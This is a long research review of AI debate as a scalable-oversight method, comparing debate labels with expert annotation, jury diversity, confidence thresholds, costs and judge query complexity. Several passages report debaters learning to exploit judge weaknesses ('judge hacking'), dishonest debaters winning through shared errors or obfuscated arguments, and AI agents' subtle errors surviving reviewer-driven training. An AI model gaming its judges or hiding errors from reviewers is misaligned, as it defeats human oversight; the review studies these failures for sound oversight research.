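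The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It then lets Bob replace the human answers to a share ε of all questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds after Bob's replacements. She will fail if her argument rests on a single human judgement, but may succeed if it draws on many separate ones.

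The share of questions that people answer wrongly, ε, depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer every debate into that 1%, and the human answers that decide the debates would then always be wrong. Researchers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters raise. Those are easy to collect from transcripts, but they may be so strange that there is no reason to expect people to answer them well.

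Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when the true answers are unknown. He also suspected that the rule gives Bob too much power. If ε is 1% and there are a million questions, Bob can replace 10,000 answers, which may include every answer relevant to the debate. In that case, Bob would win whether or not Alice was right.

The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and more time could check some of the answers. If that wasn't possible, researchers could raise ε until the method stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. The safety margin would then depend on what the work can tolerate, and people might be wrong more often than it allows for.

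### What a jury can and cannot correct

Debaters may win verdicts by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. They may learn to do this without being told to, since convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task, according to Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2026 Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries, whose members make different mistakes, could reduce the risk.

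The argument for juries begins with random errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

With seven judges the figure is 96.7%. If all of them make the same mistakes, it stays at 80% however many there are.

Suppose each of three judges has a blind spot that covers 20% of the questions, and is right about everything else. If the blind spots are identical, the majority is wrong on 20% of the questions. If they do not overlap at all, at most one judge is wrong on any question, and the majority is always right. Choosing judges with different weaknesses can therefore reduce errors more than adding similar judges. In one of the few experiments on this, enlarging panels of copies of a single model from three members to seven did not remove their shared error.

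The calculation assumes that debaters don't adapt their arguments to the jury. A debater trained against this jury will look for an argument that fools two of the three judges at once. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that a jury hold up against the worst claims debaters can reach, not just typical ones. Diversity also helps less with weaknesses that most people share. If nearly everyone gives too much weight to what they hear first, a diverse jury will too.

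### Questions on which experts disagree

In all of these proposals, there is a right answer that better judges or better rules would reach. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider tasks that have no clear criteria for a good answer, where reasonable experts may disagree and human judgement is systematically flawed. They examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether later AI systems are safe. A typical question is what an experiment on a small model implies about how a much more capable one will behave.

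Agreement among experts would not solve the problem either. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. A jury of them would have confidently labelled this true. Physicists abandoned the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers cannot count on being corrected in this way, because the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

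They also expect the errors of AI agents to be harder to catch than those of human researchers, partly because people's approval shapes the agents' training. Suppose a model makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, or 17 of the 100 in total. If training on the reviewers' verdicts then removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, the reviewers miss eight of the remaining ten. An accuracy figure measured before training would therefore greatly overstate the reviewers' reliability afterwards.

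Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can handle such questions, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same fault. Suppose ten studies would each double the odds of a conclusion on its own. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If all ten rely on the same faulty measure, together they may be worth no more than one study. Debaters who examine one study at a time could find nothing wrong with any of them, and the judge would still be far too confident.

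Sandwiching experiments would not reveal a mistake of this kind. If the experts who mark the labels share an error, a debate counts as a success when it leads the judge to the same error and as a failure when it leads the judge to the truth.

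## How debate labels compare with direct human annotation

Instead of using debate to label hard questions, people can ask non-experts to answer unaided, pay experts to answer directly, or give non-experts simpler help, such as a critique of a proposed answer. Discussions of debate often don't compare it with each of these alternatives separately. Debate may produce much better labels than unaided non-experts do and still be a poor choice if experts are affordable or if a single critique works as well.

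### Readers and judges on the same test

QuALITY's hard questions are the closest thing to a common scale for comparing debate labels with direct annotation. Pang and colleagues tested readers on them with and without time pressure, and Khan and colleagues took their debate questions from the same set, as did Michael and colleagues.

| Who answered | What they could see | Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
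| Hurried readers, Pang and colleagues | the story, for less than 45 seconds | 4 | at most 40% |
| Unaided judges, Khan and colleagues | the question and answers only | 2 | 60% |
| Debate judges, Michael and colleagues | a debate between people | 2 | 84% |
| Debate judges, Khan and colleagues | a debate between models | 2 | 88% |
| Unhurried readers, Pang and colleagues | the whole story, with no time limit | 4 | 89% |

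The 40% is an upper limit, because a question counted as hard only if at most two of the five hurried readers chose the right answer. Across all questions, hurried readers were right 48.2% of the time. A new group might do somewhat better than 40% on the hard questions, since some will have counted as hard only because a few readers guessed wrong.

The table seems to put the better group of debate judges one point behind people who had read the story. But someone with no idea of the answer is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. A simple correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly:

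share who know = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This correction gives 85% for the unhurried readers, 76% for the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, 68% for those in Michael and colleagues' debates and 20% for unaided judges. The one-point gap between the unhurried readers and the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates grows to more than nine points. The correction probably goes too far, because the debate experiments kept the most tempting wrong answer, which most mistaken readers would have chosen anyway. With two options, the unhurried readers would score about 93% if they guessed blindly whenever they didn't know, and 89% if they chose that tempting answer every time they were mistaken.

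The debate experiments also used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, while the 89% covers hard questions in general. Suppose every reader gets the same 80% of questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the rest, for an average of 92%. If experimenters keep only the questions that three readers all answered correctly, a new reader will be right on about 98% of them. The filter removes most of the questions that readers find difficult, but keeps a few that all three happened to get right. Filtering may have made the questions easier for debate judges too, but nobody has measured by how much.

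The 89% is the accuracy of a majority vote among three readers, whereas each debate figure is the accuracy of single judges. A single reader would probably score a little lower, so adjusting for this difference would favour debate. Overall, though, the adjustments tend to widen the gap, and one point is close to the smallest the gap could be.

Direct annotation was also cheap here. Pang and colleagues paid readers an average of $14.63, including bonuses, to read a story and answer its 20 questions, which took 50 to 60 minutes. That is about 73 cents per answer, or $2.19 per question with three readers. The whole dataset cost $9.10 per question, but this included writing the questions, testing them on hurried readers and discarding the bad ones. Anyone who reads well can learn a short story well enough in an hour to answer these questions, so nobody would need debate to label them.

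### Questions that take years of training

Expertise is much harder to acquire in the sciences. In 2023 Rein and others introduced GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with free use of the web. People who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for errors they later noticed.

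Non-experts can answer QuALITY questions if they have the text and enough time to read it. On GPQA, non-experts scored only nine percentage points above chance after half an hour with full web access, so a debate can contribute much more. But GPQA experts are also less accurate, and if debate judges matched a single expert, a quarter to a third of their labels would still be wrong.

Researchers often use only GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter resembles the one in the debate experiments and likewise makes experts look more reliable than they are on new questions.

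Scale, a company that supplies training data for AI models, has two experts independently solve each problem in its PhD-level data. They discuss any disagreement, and someone then checks the result, so at least three people handle every item. If each of them spent as long as GPQA's non-experts did, a label would take an hour and a half of specialist time. By comparison, three QuALITY readers spent a total of about eight minutes on each question.

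### Experts who disagree

Even people with the right training often give different labels. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, asked three PhD-level biomedical experts to read model-written answers to clinical questions and mark whether each answer stated certain required claims. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

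κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' average kappa was 0.48. If two people each marked 70% of claims as "stated", they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.48 would mean that they agreed on about 78%. On a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, the panel reached 0.53. Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided beforehand to require 0.80 before using the experts to certify a model as a judge, so they did not certify it. They work for the company whose search tool they were testing, but the experts' poor agreement does not make the tool look better.

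Human annotators seem to disagree most on the questions for which people would most want a debate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between subject experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models labelled inconsistently. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used professional annotators without special knowledge, and the share of items on which at least four of five chose the same label ranged from 90% on one task to 45% on another, which had instructions more than 27,000 characters long.

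Low agreement between human labellers can be the fault of the labelling scheme rather than the people. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had two people judge whether later astronomy papers had answered, partly addressed or ignored 90 research questions. Their kappa was only 0.17, which Mao blames on the categories. The leading models agreed with each other much more, at 0.60, so comparing only the models would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were.

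These errors affect any score that debate gets against expert labels. Suppose that debate is right on a share a of two-option questions and the experts on a share e, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

agreement = a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

If debate and expert labels are each right 90% of the time on two-answer questions, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on only 82% of questions. Scoring debate by its agreement with experts therefore makes it look less accurate than they are when it is equally accurate. Even a debate that always reached the truth would score only 90%. Mistakes that debate judges and experts share raise the score, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while sharing a bias.

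### A critique instead of a debate

Comparing debate with other ways of helping non-experts matters most when experts are unavailable. Talking with an unreliable assistant helped people in the reading trial by Bowman and colleagues. Another option is to show people a critique of the answer they are evaluating. Saunders and others tried this with summaries in 2022, and McAleese and others with model-written code in 2024. Elasky and colleagues write that the critiques helped people find flaws but sometimes described problems that did not exist. Saunders and others also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

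The critics in Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, which used much newer models, approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in right ones, especially on logic puzzles. A single critique also worked as well as a full debate wherever debate helped. Critique is therefore the strongest alternative to debate among the kinds of help that take less work, at least for answers that a judge can check. But the judges in those experiments were models, so the result does not show how close people with critiques would come to expert labels.

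### Crowd workers who argue

Before language models could argue well, researchers had crowd workers argue with each other. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. Under the task's tricky rules, having held national office counted as having lived in the country, but being born in a city did not by itself count as having lived there. Each worker gave an answer and explained it, then read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and could switch.

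In a test on ten sentences, workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, and those who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time. More than half of this gain came before they read any opposing argument, since their initial answers were already 66% correct. Having to explain their answers may have made workers more careful, or it may have discouraged careless workers from taking part.

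Drapeau and colleagues then compared methods at equal cost, spending up to $1.20 per sentence on 20 sentences.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58% |
| Votes weighted by each worker's estimated reliability | 64% |
| MicroTalk | 84% |

Voting stopped improving after three or four workers, because most workers were wrong about many of these sentences and more votes only confirmed the mistake. When workers argue, a minority who are right can try to persuade the others.

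The size of the gain is less certain. The correct answer was "yes" for all 20 sentences, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised the score. MicroTalk also did best when it used only workers who wrote complex explanations, and the budget did not cover training and screening workers.

Some of the findings resemble problems later found with debate. In early trials, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Showing workers arguments for both sides from the start did not help, and Parrish and colleagues found much the same six years later. When the researchers wrote the opposing arguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46% of the time instead of 20%, but the changes were no more likely to be improvements.

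*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who disagreed and had them argue in a live chat. On 23 questions about where people had lived, individual accuracy rose by 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 points when workers read a single opposing argument, as in MicroTalk. In a word-association game with seven to ten possible answers, it rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though with only 12 people and seven questions. These figures describe individual workers before and after arguing, so they are not comparable with MicroTalk's accuracy against majority vote.

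Replies seem to have mattered more here than in the model debates, where extra rounds added little. One reason may be that the workers argued for answers they believed and could change their minds. In the first task, Chen and colleagues attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. But some of the benefit may have come from thinking about the question for longer, since a chat took a worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering.

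Workers also carried arguments from one chat into the next. This can spread mistakes as well as correct answers through a group, and agreement among workers who have talked to each other is weaker evidence than independent agreement. Schaekermann et al. (2018) point out that work of this kind assumes every disagreement can be resolved. That assumption is reasonable when a written rule covers the question, but less so for some disagreements among clinical experts.

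### Finding errors in existing labels

Debate can also be used to check labels that people have already produced. Scale describes a system in which two models solve a problem independently, then debate if they disagree with each other or the human's solution. A third model decides whether the human's solution is right. On difficult problems from Scale's own collection, the system caught 82% of wrong answers, while a single model caught 23%. Scale bases its claim that adding debate to human review can help detect four times as many incorrect answers on this comparison with a single model, not on a comparison with human reviewers.

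The system also wrongly flagged more correct answers than a single model did, by an average of 29 percentage points across the tests. This matters more when fewer labels are wrong. Half the test answers were wrong, but a real set of expert labels should contain far fewer errors. If 90 of 1,000 labels were wrong, debate would catch about 74 of them at the rates above, and a single model about 21. Debate would also flag about 264 more correct labels, or five for each additional error caught, and an expert would have to recheck them all.

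Scale reports that in production, the share of items that final reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1% after screening by debate. Scale also gave experts feedback from debates while they worked. Only 15% of the experts engaged with the feedback, but 87% of those who did changed a wrong answer to the right one. People who choose to read feedback may be the most willing to reconsider, so that 87% might be lower if everyone had to read it. In both uses, the debates made expert labels more accurate but did not replace the experts.

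Elasky and colleagues used debates to look for problems in BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 programming tasks in which automatic tests determine whether a program is correct. They had models debate solutions to each task. Another model then read the debate, along with the instructions, the tests and a reference solution, and looked for problems. It found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks (646). The most common problem was an instruction with more than one reasonable meaning.

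One task was to return a series of dates from a start date to an end date, including both. From January 1 to January 10, that is ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters' programs returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them wrong. In another task, the test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

Errors like these can make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on the unrevised benchmark, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the programs that had failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed solution. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference largely to faulty instructions and tests. When a test is wrong, a critic can truthfully say that a valid program fails it, and the proposer can truthfully defend the program.

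Some suspicion is reasonable when researchers revise an answer key after a disappointing result, but the audit also found nine of ten problems that users had already reported publicly, and the paper's main results come from other benchmarks. However, nobody ran the same audit without the debates, and a model that read only the instructions and tests might have found most of the faults.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

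Drapeau and colleagues compared argument with voting at equal spending, but the votes came from other crowd workers, not experts. In the main debate experiments, neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues paid people with full access to the stories to label the same questions on the same budget, so their results cannot show whether debate or direct annotation gives more correct labels for the money.

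Several debate verdicts can together be more accurate than one expert label and cost less, even if each verdict is less accurate on its own. Suppose an expert label costs $20 and is right 80% of the time, while a debate verdict costs $5 and is right 75% of the time. Three verdicts on the same question would cost $15, and their majority would be right 84% of the time if the judges' errors were independent.

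A fair study would give debate judges and expert annotators the same questions, including those on which experts disagree. The debate budget would have to cover the models, the judges' training and time, and any discarded labels, and the expert budget second opinions and discussions. Some of the money should also go to labels from non-experts who see a single critique, since debate might beat expert annotation on cost and still lose to this method.

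The study would also need an answer key that neither group had produced, such as a program's output or the result of a later experiment. A key written by a panel of specialists would favour experts who share the panel's assumptions. Expert labels would not be available for questions beyond any expert, but researchers could use questions of increasing difficulty and see whether debate becomes more accurate relative to direct annotation as the experts begin to fail.

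## How many labels to keep, and what each one costs

Anyone who discards doubtful verdicts ends up with a more accurate set of labels but a smaller one, and has still paid for every debate. Khan and colleagues measured this trade-off in debates that human judges read without asking questions. When they dropped every verdict below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Applied to 1,000 questions with 88% accuracy overall, the threshold would have these effects:

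| | Labels | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |
| At least 75% confidence | 650 | 611 | 39 | 94% |
| Below 75% confidence (discarded) | 350 | 269 | 81 | 77% |

The threshold removes about two thirds of the false labels, but it also removes 3.3 right labels for every wrong one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a false label does. If a false label does h times as much harm as a right label does good, keeping a label helps on average only when

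probability that the label is right > h ÷ (1 + h)

With h at 3, the cut-off is 75%. There is some reason to think that h is above 1, because a model can learn faulty reasoning from a false label, while a missing label only leaves it with one less example to learn from. Elasky and colleagues make this argument about rewards. Presumably h is lower for random errors than for systematic ones. None of the debate experiments measured h, so 75% is a convenient cut-off that nobody has shown to be best.

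### Which questions drop out

The questions that meet the threshold are probably the easier ones, because judges tend to be unsure when neither side produces a decisive passage. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and judges reach 75% confidence on 85% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. That leaves 425 easy questions and 225 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 50% to 35%. If 97.5% of the easy labels and 87.5% of the hard ones are right, the whole set is still 94% accurate.

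A model trained on this set would see fewer hard examples, and the labels on those would be less reliable than you would expect from the 94%. A test made from the same set would overstate any model's ability. Running more debates would replace the lost labels but would not restore the share of hard questions, which are the ones people most want debate to help with.

Some verdicts are doubtful more because of the debate than because of the question. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each judge, so two judges with the same question read different arguments. If one judge was unsure because the honest debater had picked poor quotations, a second debate on the same question might resolve the doubt.

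### How far to trust a judge's confidence

How well a threshold works depends on how accurate the confidence ratings are. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were underconfident, as the table above also implies. The discarded verdicts had stated confidences of 55% to 70%, but about 77% of them were right. Someone who relied on these ratings to discard only labels with less than a 75% chance of being right would have discarded many that met the standard.

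Khan and colleagues first showed these judges a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many wrongly concluded that they should always state the maximum. The researchers dropped the score and had everyone spend an hour or two practising with a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

Michael and colleagues found the opposite problem at the top of the scale. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten-point bands of confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. The error was 0.11 for debates between people and 0.17 for consultancies with people. With GPT-4 as the expert, it was 0.16 for debates and 0.17 for consultancies.

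In the human debates, judges tended to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it. Keeping only verdicts with at least 95% confidence would still have left 12% of the labels wrong, compared with 16% if every verdict were kept. The calibration game and the 95% cap on confidence may explain why Khan and colleagues' judges did better, but the two studies also differed in their judges and debaters.

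Calibration was worse on questions about the real world, where judges already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than always saying 50%, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy.

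*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested confidence thresholds on claims about science and technology. Without a threshold, people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Keeping only verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 added one more point and left 27.6% of the verdicts, so out of 1,000 labels, 276 would remain and 69 of those would be wrong. Confidence partly predicted accuracy in this study, but in Liu and colleagues' detective debates the most confident judges were right less than half the time, so a threshold would not have helped.

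### Thresholds for model judges

A model gives its confidence along with its verdict, so collecting it takes little extra work. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts that their human judges had read, and found it consistently overconfident. Sometimes it was more than 98% confident in one answer, then just as confident in the other when the two answers swapped places. Averaging its confidence in an answer across both orders gives about 50%, so even a low threshold would catch these cases, though it would miss those where the model is confidently wrong in both orders.

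One common correction, temperature scaling, adjusts every probability by the same rule:

new odds = (old odds)^(1 ÷ T)

If T is above 1, the rule pulls probabilities toward 50%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted T for a model judge on three tasks, using 32 to 64 labelled judgements for each. On a test of spotting made-up answers, T was 4.45, which turns 99% confidence into 74%. The corrected probabilities matched the outcomes better on 2,920 new judgements from that test. On the other two tasks, which involved choosing the better of two responses, the correction made the match worse.

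Even a successful correction to a judge's confidence leaves its verdicts in the same order from least to most confident. The correction can help someone choose a threshold, but it cannot make the judge better at distinguishing its good verdicts from its bad ones.

*SCOPE* (2026) skips the correction and sets the threshold from questions with known answers. If the target is at most 5% false labels, each wrong verdict above the threshold counts 0.95 against it and each right one counts 0.05 in its favour, so it takes 19 right verdicts to offset a wrong one. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the right verdicts offset the wrong ones, with a margin because the sample is limited. The error rate then stays under the target on average if the new questions are like the labelled ones, which is hard to ensure when nobody can answer the new ones.

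A judge can also be almost as confident in some errors as in correct verdicts. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a panel of models judged whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. The models could decline to take a side, but sometimes took one when they should not have. Their mean confidence was 0.90 for 28 of these mistakes and 0.93 for correct verdicts. No threshold in the tested range removed the mistakes without also removing correct verdicts. The same could happen in a debate between two fixed answers when both are partly right, because the judge has no way to say so.

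### Asking again instead of discarding

Collecting several verdicts on each question also makes labels more accurate. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate repeatedly, with some randomness in its reasoning, and took the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19% of the errors, but more votes brought no further improvement.

Those two figures imply that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time. Combining independent verdicts would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points, so the repeated verdicts must have shared many of their mistakes, as expected when one model rereads the same transcript.

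In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a judge accepts the consultant's answer 94% of the time when it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong. Its accuracy is

(94% + 14%) ÷ 2 = 54%

With three independent votes, the majority accepts right answers 99% of the time and wrong ones 95% of the time, so accuracy falls to about 52%. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has. In debate the judge tended toward the right answer, but in consultancy it tended to agree with the consultant.

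Pooling verdicts worked better with human judges. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on each question, weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript, so pooling could cancel debaters' mistakes as well as judges'. The researchers could not tell which effect mattered more.

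The highest accuracy, 98%, took six verdicts per question. With a budget of 1,000 verdicts, six per question would produce about 167 labels, of which around 163 would be right. One verdict per question with the 75% threshold would produce 611 right labels and 39 wrong ones. Pooling therefore produces far fewer labels from the same budget, but it keeps the hard questions. A compromise that uses fewer verdicts might be to ask for second and third verdicts only where the first judge was unsure, though Khan and colleagues did not test this.

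### What a verdict costs

Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour. The judges spent more than 1,000 hours on the study and gave 6,476 verdicts in all, which works out at about nine minutes and $5.40 per verdict. Discarded verdicts raise the price of the remaining labels:

cost per kept label = cost per verdict ÷ coverage

Keeping only 65% of the labels raises the cost of each kept label from $5.40 to $8.31. This excludes the cost of running the debaters, which was not trivial. Each debate had six arguments, each chosen as the best of 16 drafts, so a model had to rate 96 drafts to produce one transcript.

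So a verdict cost about seven times the 73 cents per answer that Pang and colleagues paid people who had read the story. This is partly because the judges' hourly pay was higher. The readers could also answer many questions after reading one story, while a debate judge started afresh each time.

Preparing the judges took time too. Each of Khan and colleagues' 30 recruits spent a week on 24 training questions and another week on 24 harder ones before the team chose its final 21 judges. The team then ran seven smaller experiments to refine the procedure. Only 953 of the 6,476 verdicts come from the main test. A large labelling project could spread this work over many more labels, but would have to repeat some of it whenever it hired new judges.

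Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results. Their human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and their human consultancies lasted 4.0. A session was about 1,000 words long, and a debate revealed 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters. This is very little reading compared with the whole story, which suggests that a judge's workload need not grow in proportion to the length of the source. However, these questions depended on a few passages, and a dispute over a hundred scientific papers might not.

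The most obvious saving is a shorter debate. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and a one-round debate would have at most 300 words instead of 900. Human judges may need more rounds. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful. Michael and colleagues found that judges often stopped too soon, even though the scoring rule gave them a reason to continue. They suspect that the effort of judging another round, which the rule didn't account for, discouraged the judges.

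Letting judges question the debaters is easier to drop, because it did not improve accuracy and made them wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. Without questions, a project can generate all its transcripts in advance.

### Running out of unfamiliar questions

Experiments with human judges also use up questions quickly. A judge who has read one debate about a story knows something about its plot, so Khan and colleagues never gave a judge two questions about the same story. This rule and their other filters left only 200 questions for all the experiments with people.

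The problem would be worse in a real subject. Michael and colleagues point out that it may be hard to find both suitable questions and suitable judges outside fiction, and that judges become familiar with a topic as they label questions about it. For example, someone who has judged 50 debates about immunology is no longer a complete outsider.

If what the judges have learned is true, it may help a project that only wants correct labels. It is more of a problem for researchers who want to measure debate, because they can no longer tell whether a right verdict came from the debate or from the judge's memory. It also matters to anyone training a model judge on the verdicts, because the model should learn to weigh arguments instead of recalling answers.

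### How few bits a judge could read

In theory, a judge could read far fewer than 900 words. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity for yes-or-no questions about a string of n bits. It is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the string and the transcript combined, so that the honest debater can guarantee the right verdict whatever the opponent does.

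Suppose that a computation can answer the question in s steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Then

Debate Query Complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The proof uses a form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of each of the s steps. Bob either accepts her work or names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which step Bob named, and three more to see Alice's result for that step and its two inputs.

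A small example is the question of whether the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 contains an odd number of 1s. It does, because it contains five. The computation has seven steps. The first four steps take the bits in pairs and record a 1 if exactly one bit in the pair is 1, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1. The next two steps do the same with these results and give 1 and 0. The last step combines those two and gives 1, meaning odd.

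Alice wants to convince the judge that the number is even, so she has to falsify a step. She writes 0 for the third pair and does the rest correctly, which makes her final result 0. Bob names step three. The judge reads three bits to learn which step he means, then Alice's 0 and the two inputs, 0 and 1. Step three should have given 1, so Bob wins after the judge reads six bits.

Six bits is only slightly fewer than the eight in the whole string, but the number the judge reads grows very slowly as the computation gets longer. For a string of a million bits, which needs about a million steps, the judge would read about 23 bits. For a computation with a trillion steps, the judge would read about 43.

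Brown-Cohen and colleagues go on to prove that this efficiency extends to any problem that a debate of manageable length can settle. For each such problem, there is a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of n. The judge's checking is itself a computation, so Alice can write that out too, and Bob can challenge a step of it. Little improvement is possible, because a judge must read at least log₂(n) bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of the data, and choosing at random which bits to read barely helps.

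These results limit how much the judge reads, but not how long the judge takes. In the example, everyone knows in advance what step three is supposed to do, so checking it takes a moment. A step in an argument about a character's motives or a drug trial has no fixed rule, so the judge may have to read several pages to understand what it claims and then think for an hour about whether it follows. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges read 900 words, or roughly 43,000 bits as plain text, and spent part of the nine minutes per verdict weighing the arguments and writing an explanation.

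The measure also leaves out the debaters' work. Alice has to write out a million steps so that the judge can read 23 bits. The theorem assumes that Bob can always find the false step, which he cannot do when the argument is obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power, when the answer depends on human judgement, and when the debaters are language models.

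A judge who checks a single step also has no second chance to notice a mistake. If people misjudge 5% of the steps that reach them, they will decide 5% of those debates wrongly, however carefully Alice and Bob have narrowed the dispute. Having three people check the same step would reduce random errors and still require very little reading, but it would triple the human time.

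## Human judges or weaker AI judges

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study took about nine minutes per verdict. Training a model through debate could take many thousands of verdicts, so most proposals use a weaker model as the judge, which is faster and cheaper. But much of the best evidence for debate comes from studies with human judges, and a model may not respond to arguments as people do.

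In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text experiments, debate raised the accuracy of both human judges and weaker AI judges by about 28 percentage points. But hiding the text guarantees that the judge lacks the facts, whereas on most real questions the judge already has a belief, which may be wrong.

### People who start with a mistaken belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and others, put the same 100 questions to people and models, ten on each of ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each question offered a true statement and a false one that fitted a mistaken general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably accept that the United States gave up on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s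 because research showed it was not viable. In fact, the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

The researchers analysed answers from 507 people in five versions of the experiment. In each version, about half the participants held the mistaken general belief. Each participant picked a statement, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could learn from an earlier debate.

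| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, accurate general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate was significant (p = .028). In debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

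The debate group's accuracy started ten points below the consultancy group's, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, but with groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence for debate here is therefore that it corrected many more people than it misled.

An accuracy of 57.6% is poor for labelling. Out of 1,000 labels, 424 would be wrong, compared with 500 from tossing a coin. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so we can't be sure that the judges did better than guessing. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would need about 70 such judges to get 90% of labels right. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because people with the mistaken belief still chose the false statement more often than the true one. Wherever a misconception is common, the labels would tend to repeat it.

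These judges had little to check the arguments against, which may be why they did much worse than the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, who had verified quotations and were right 88% of the time. In the supersonic debate, one side said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other denied that anyone had built an aircraft capable of reliable supersonic commercial flight. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so the judges had to decide which debater sounded better informed.

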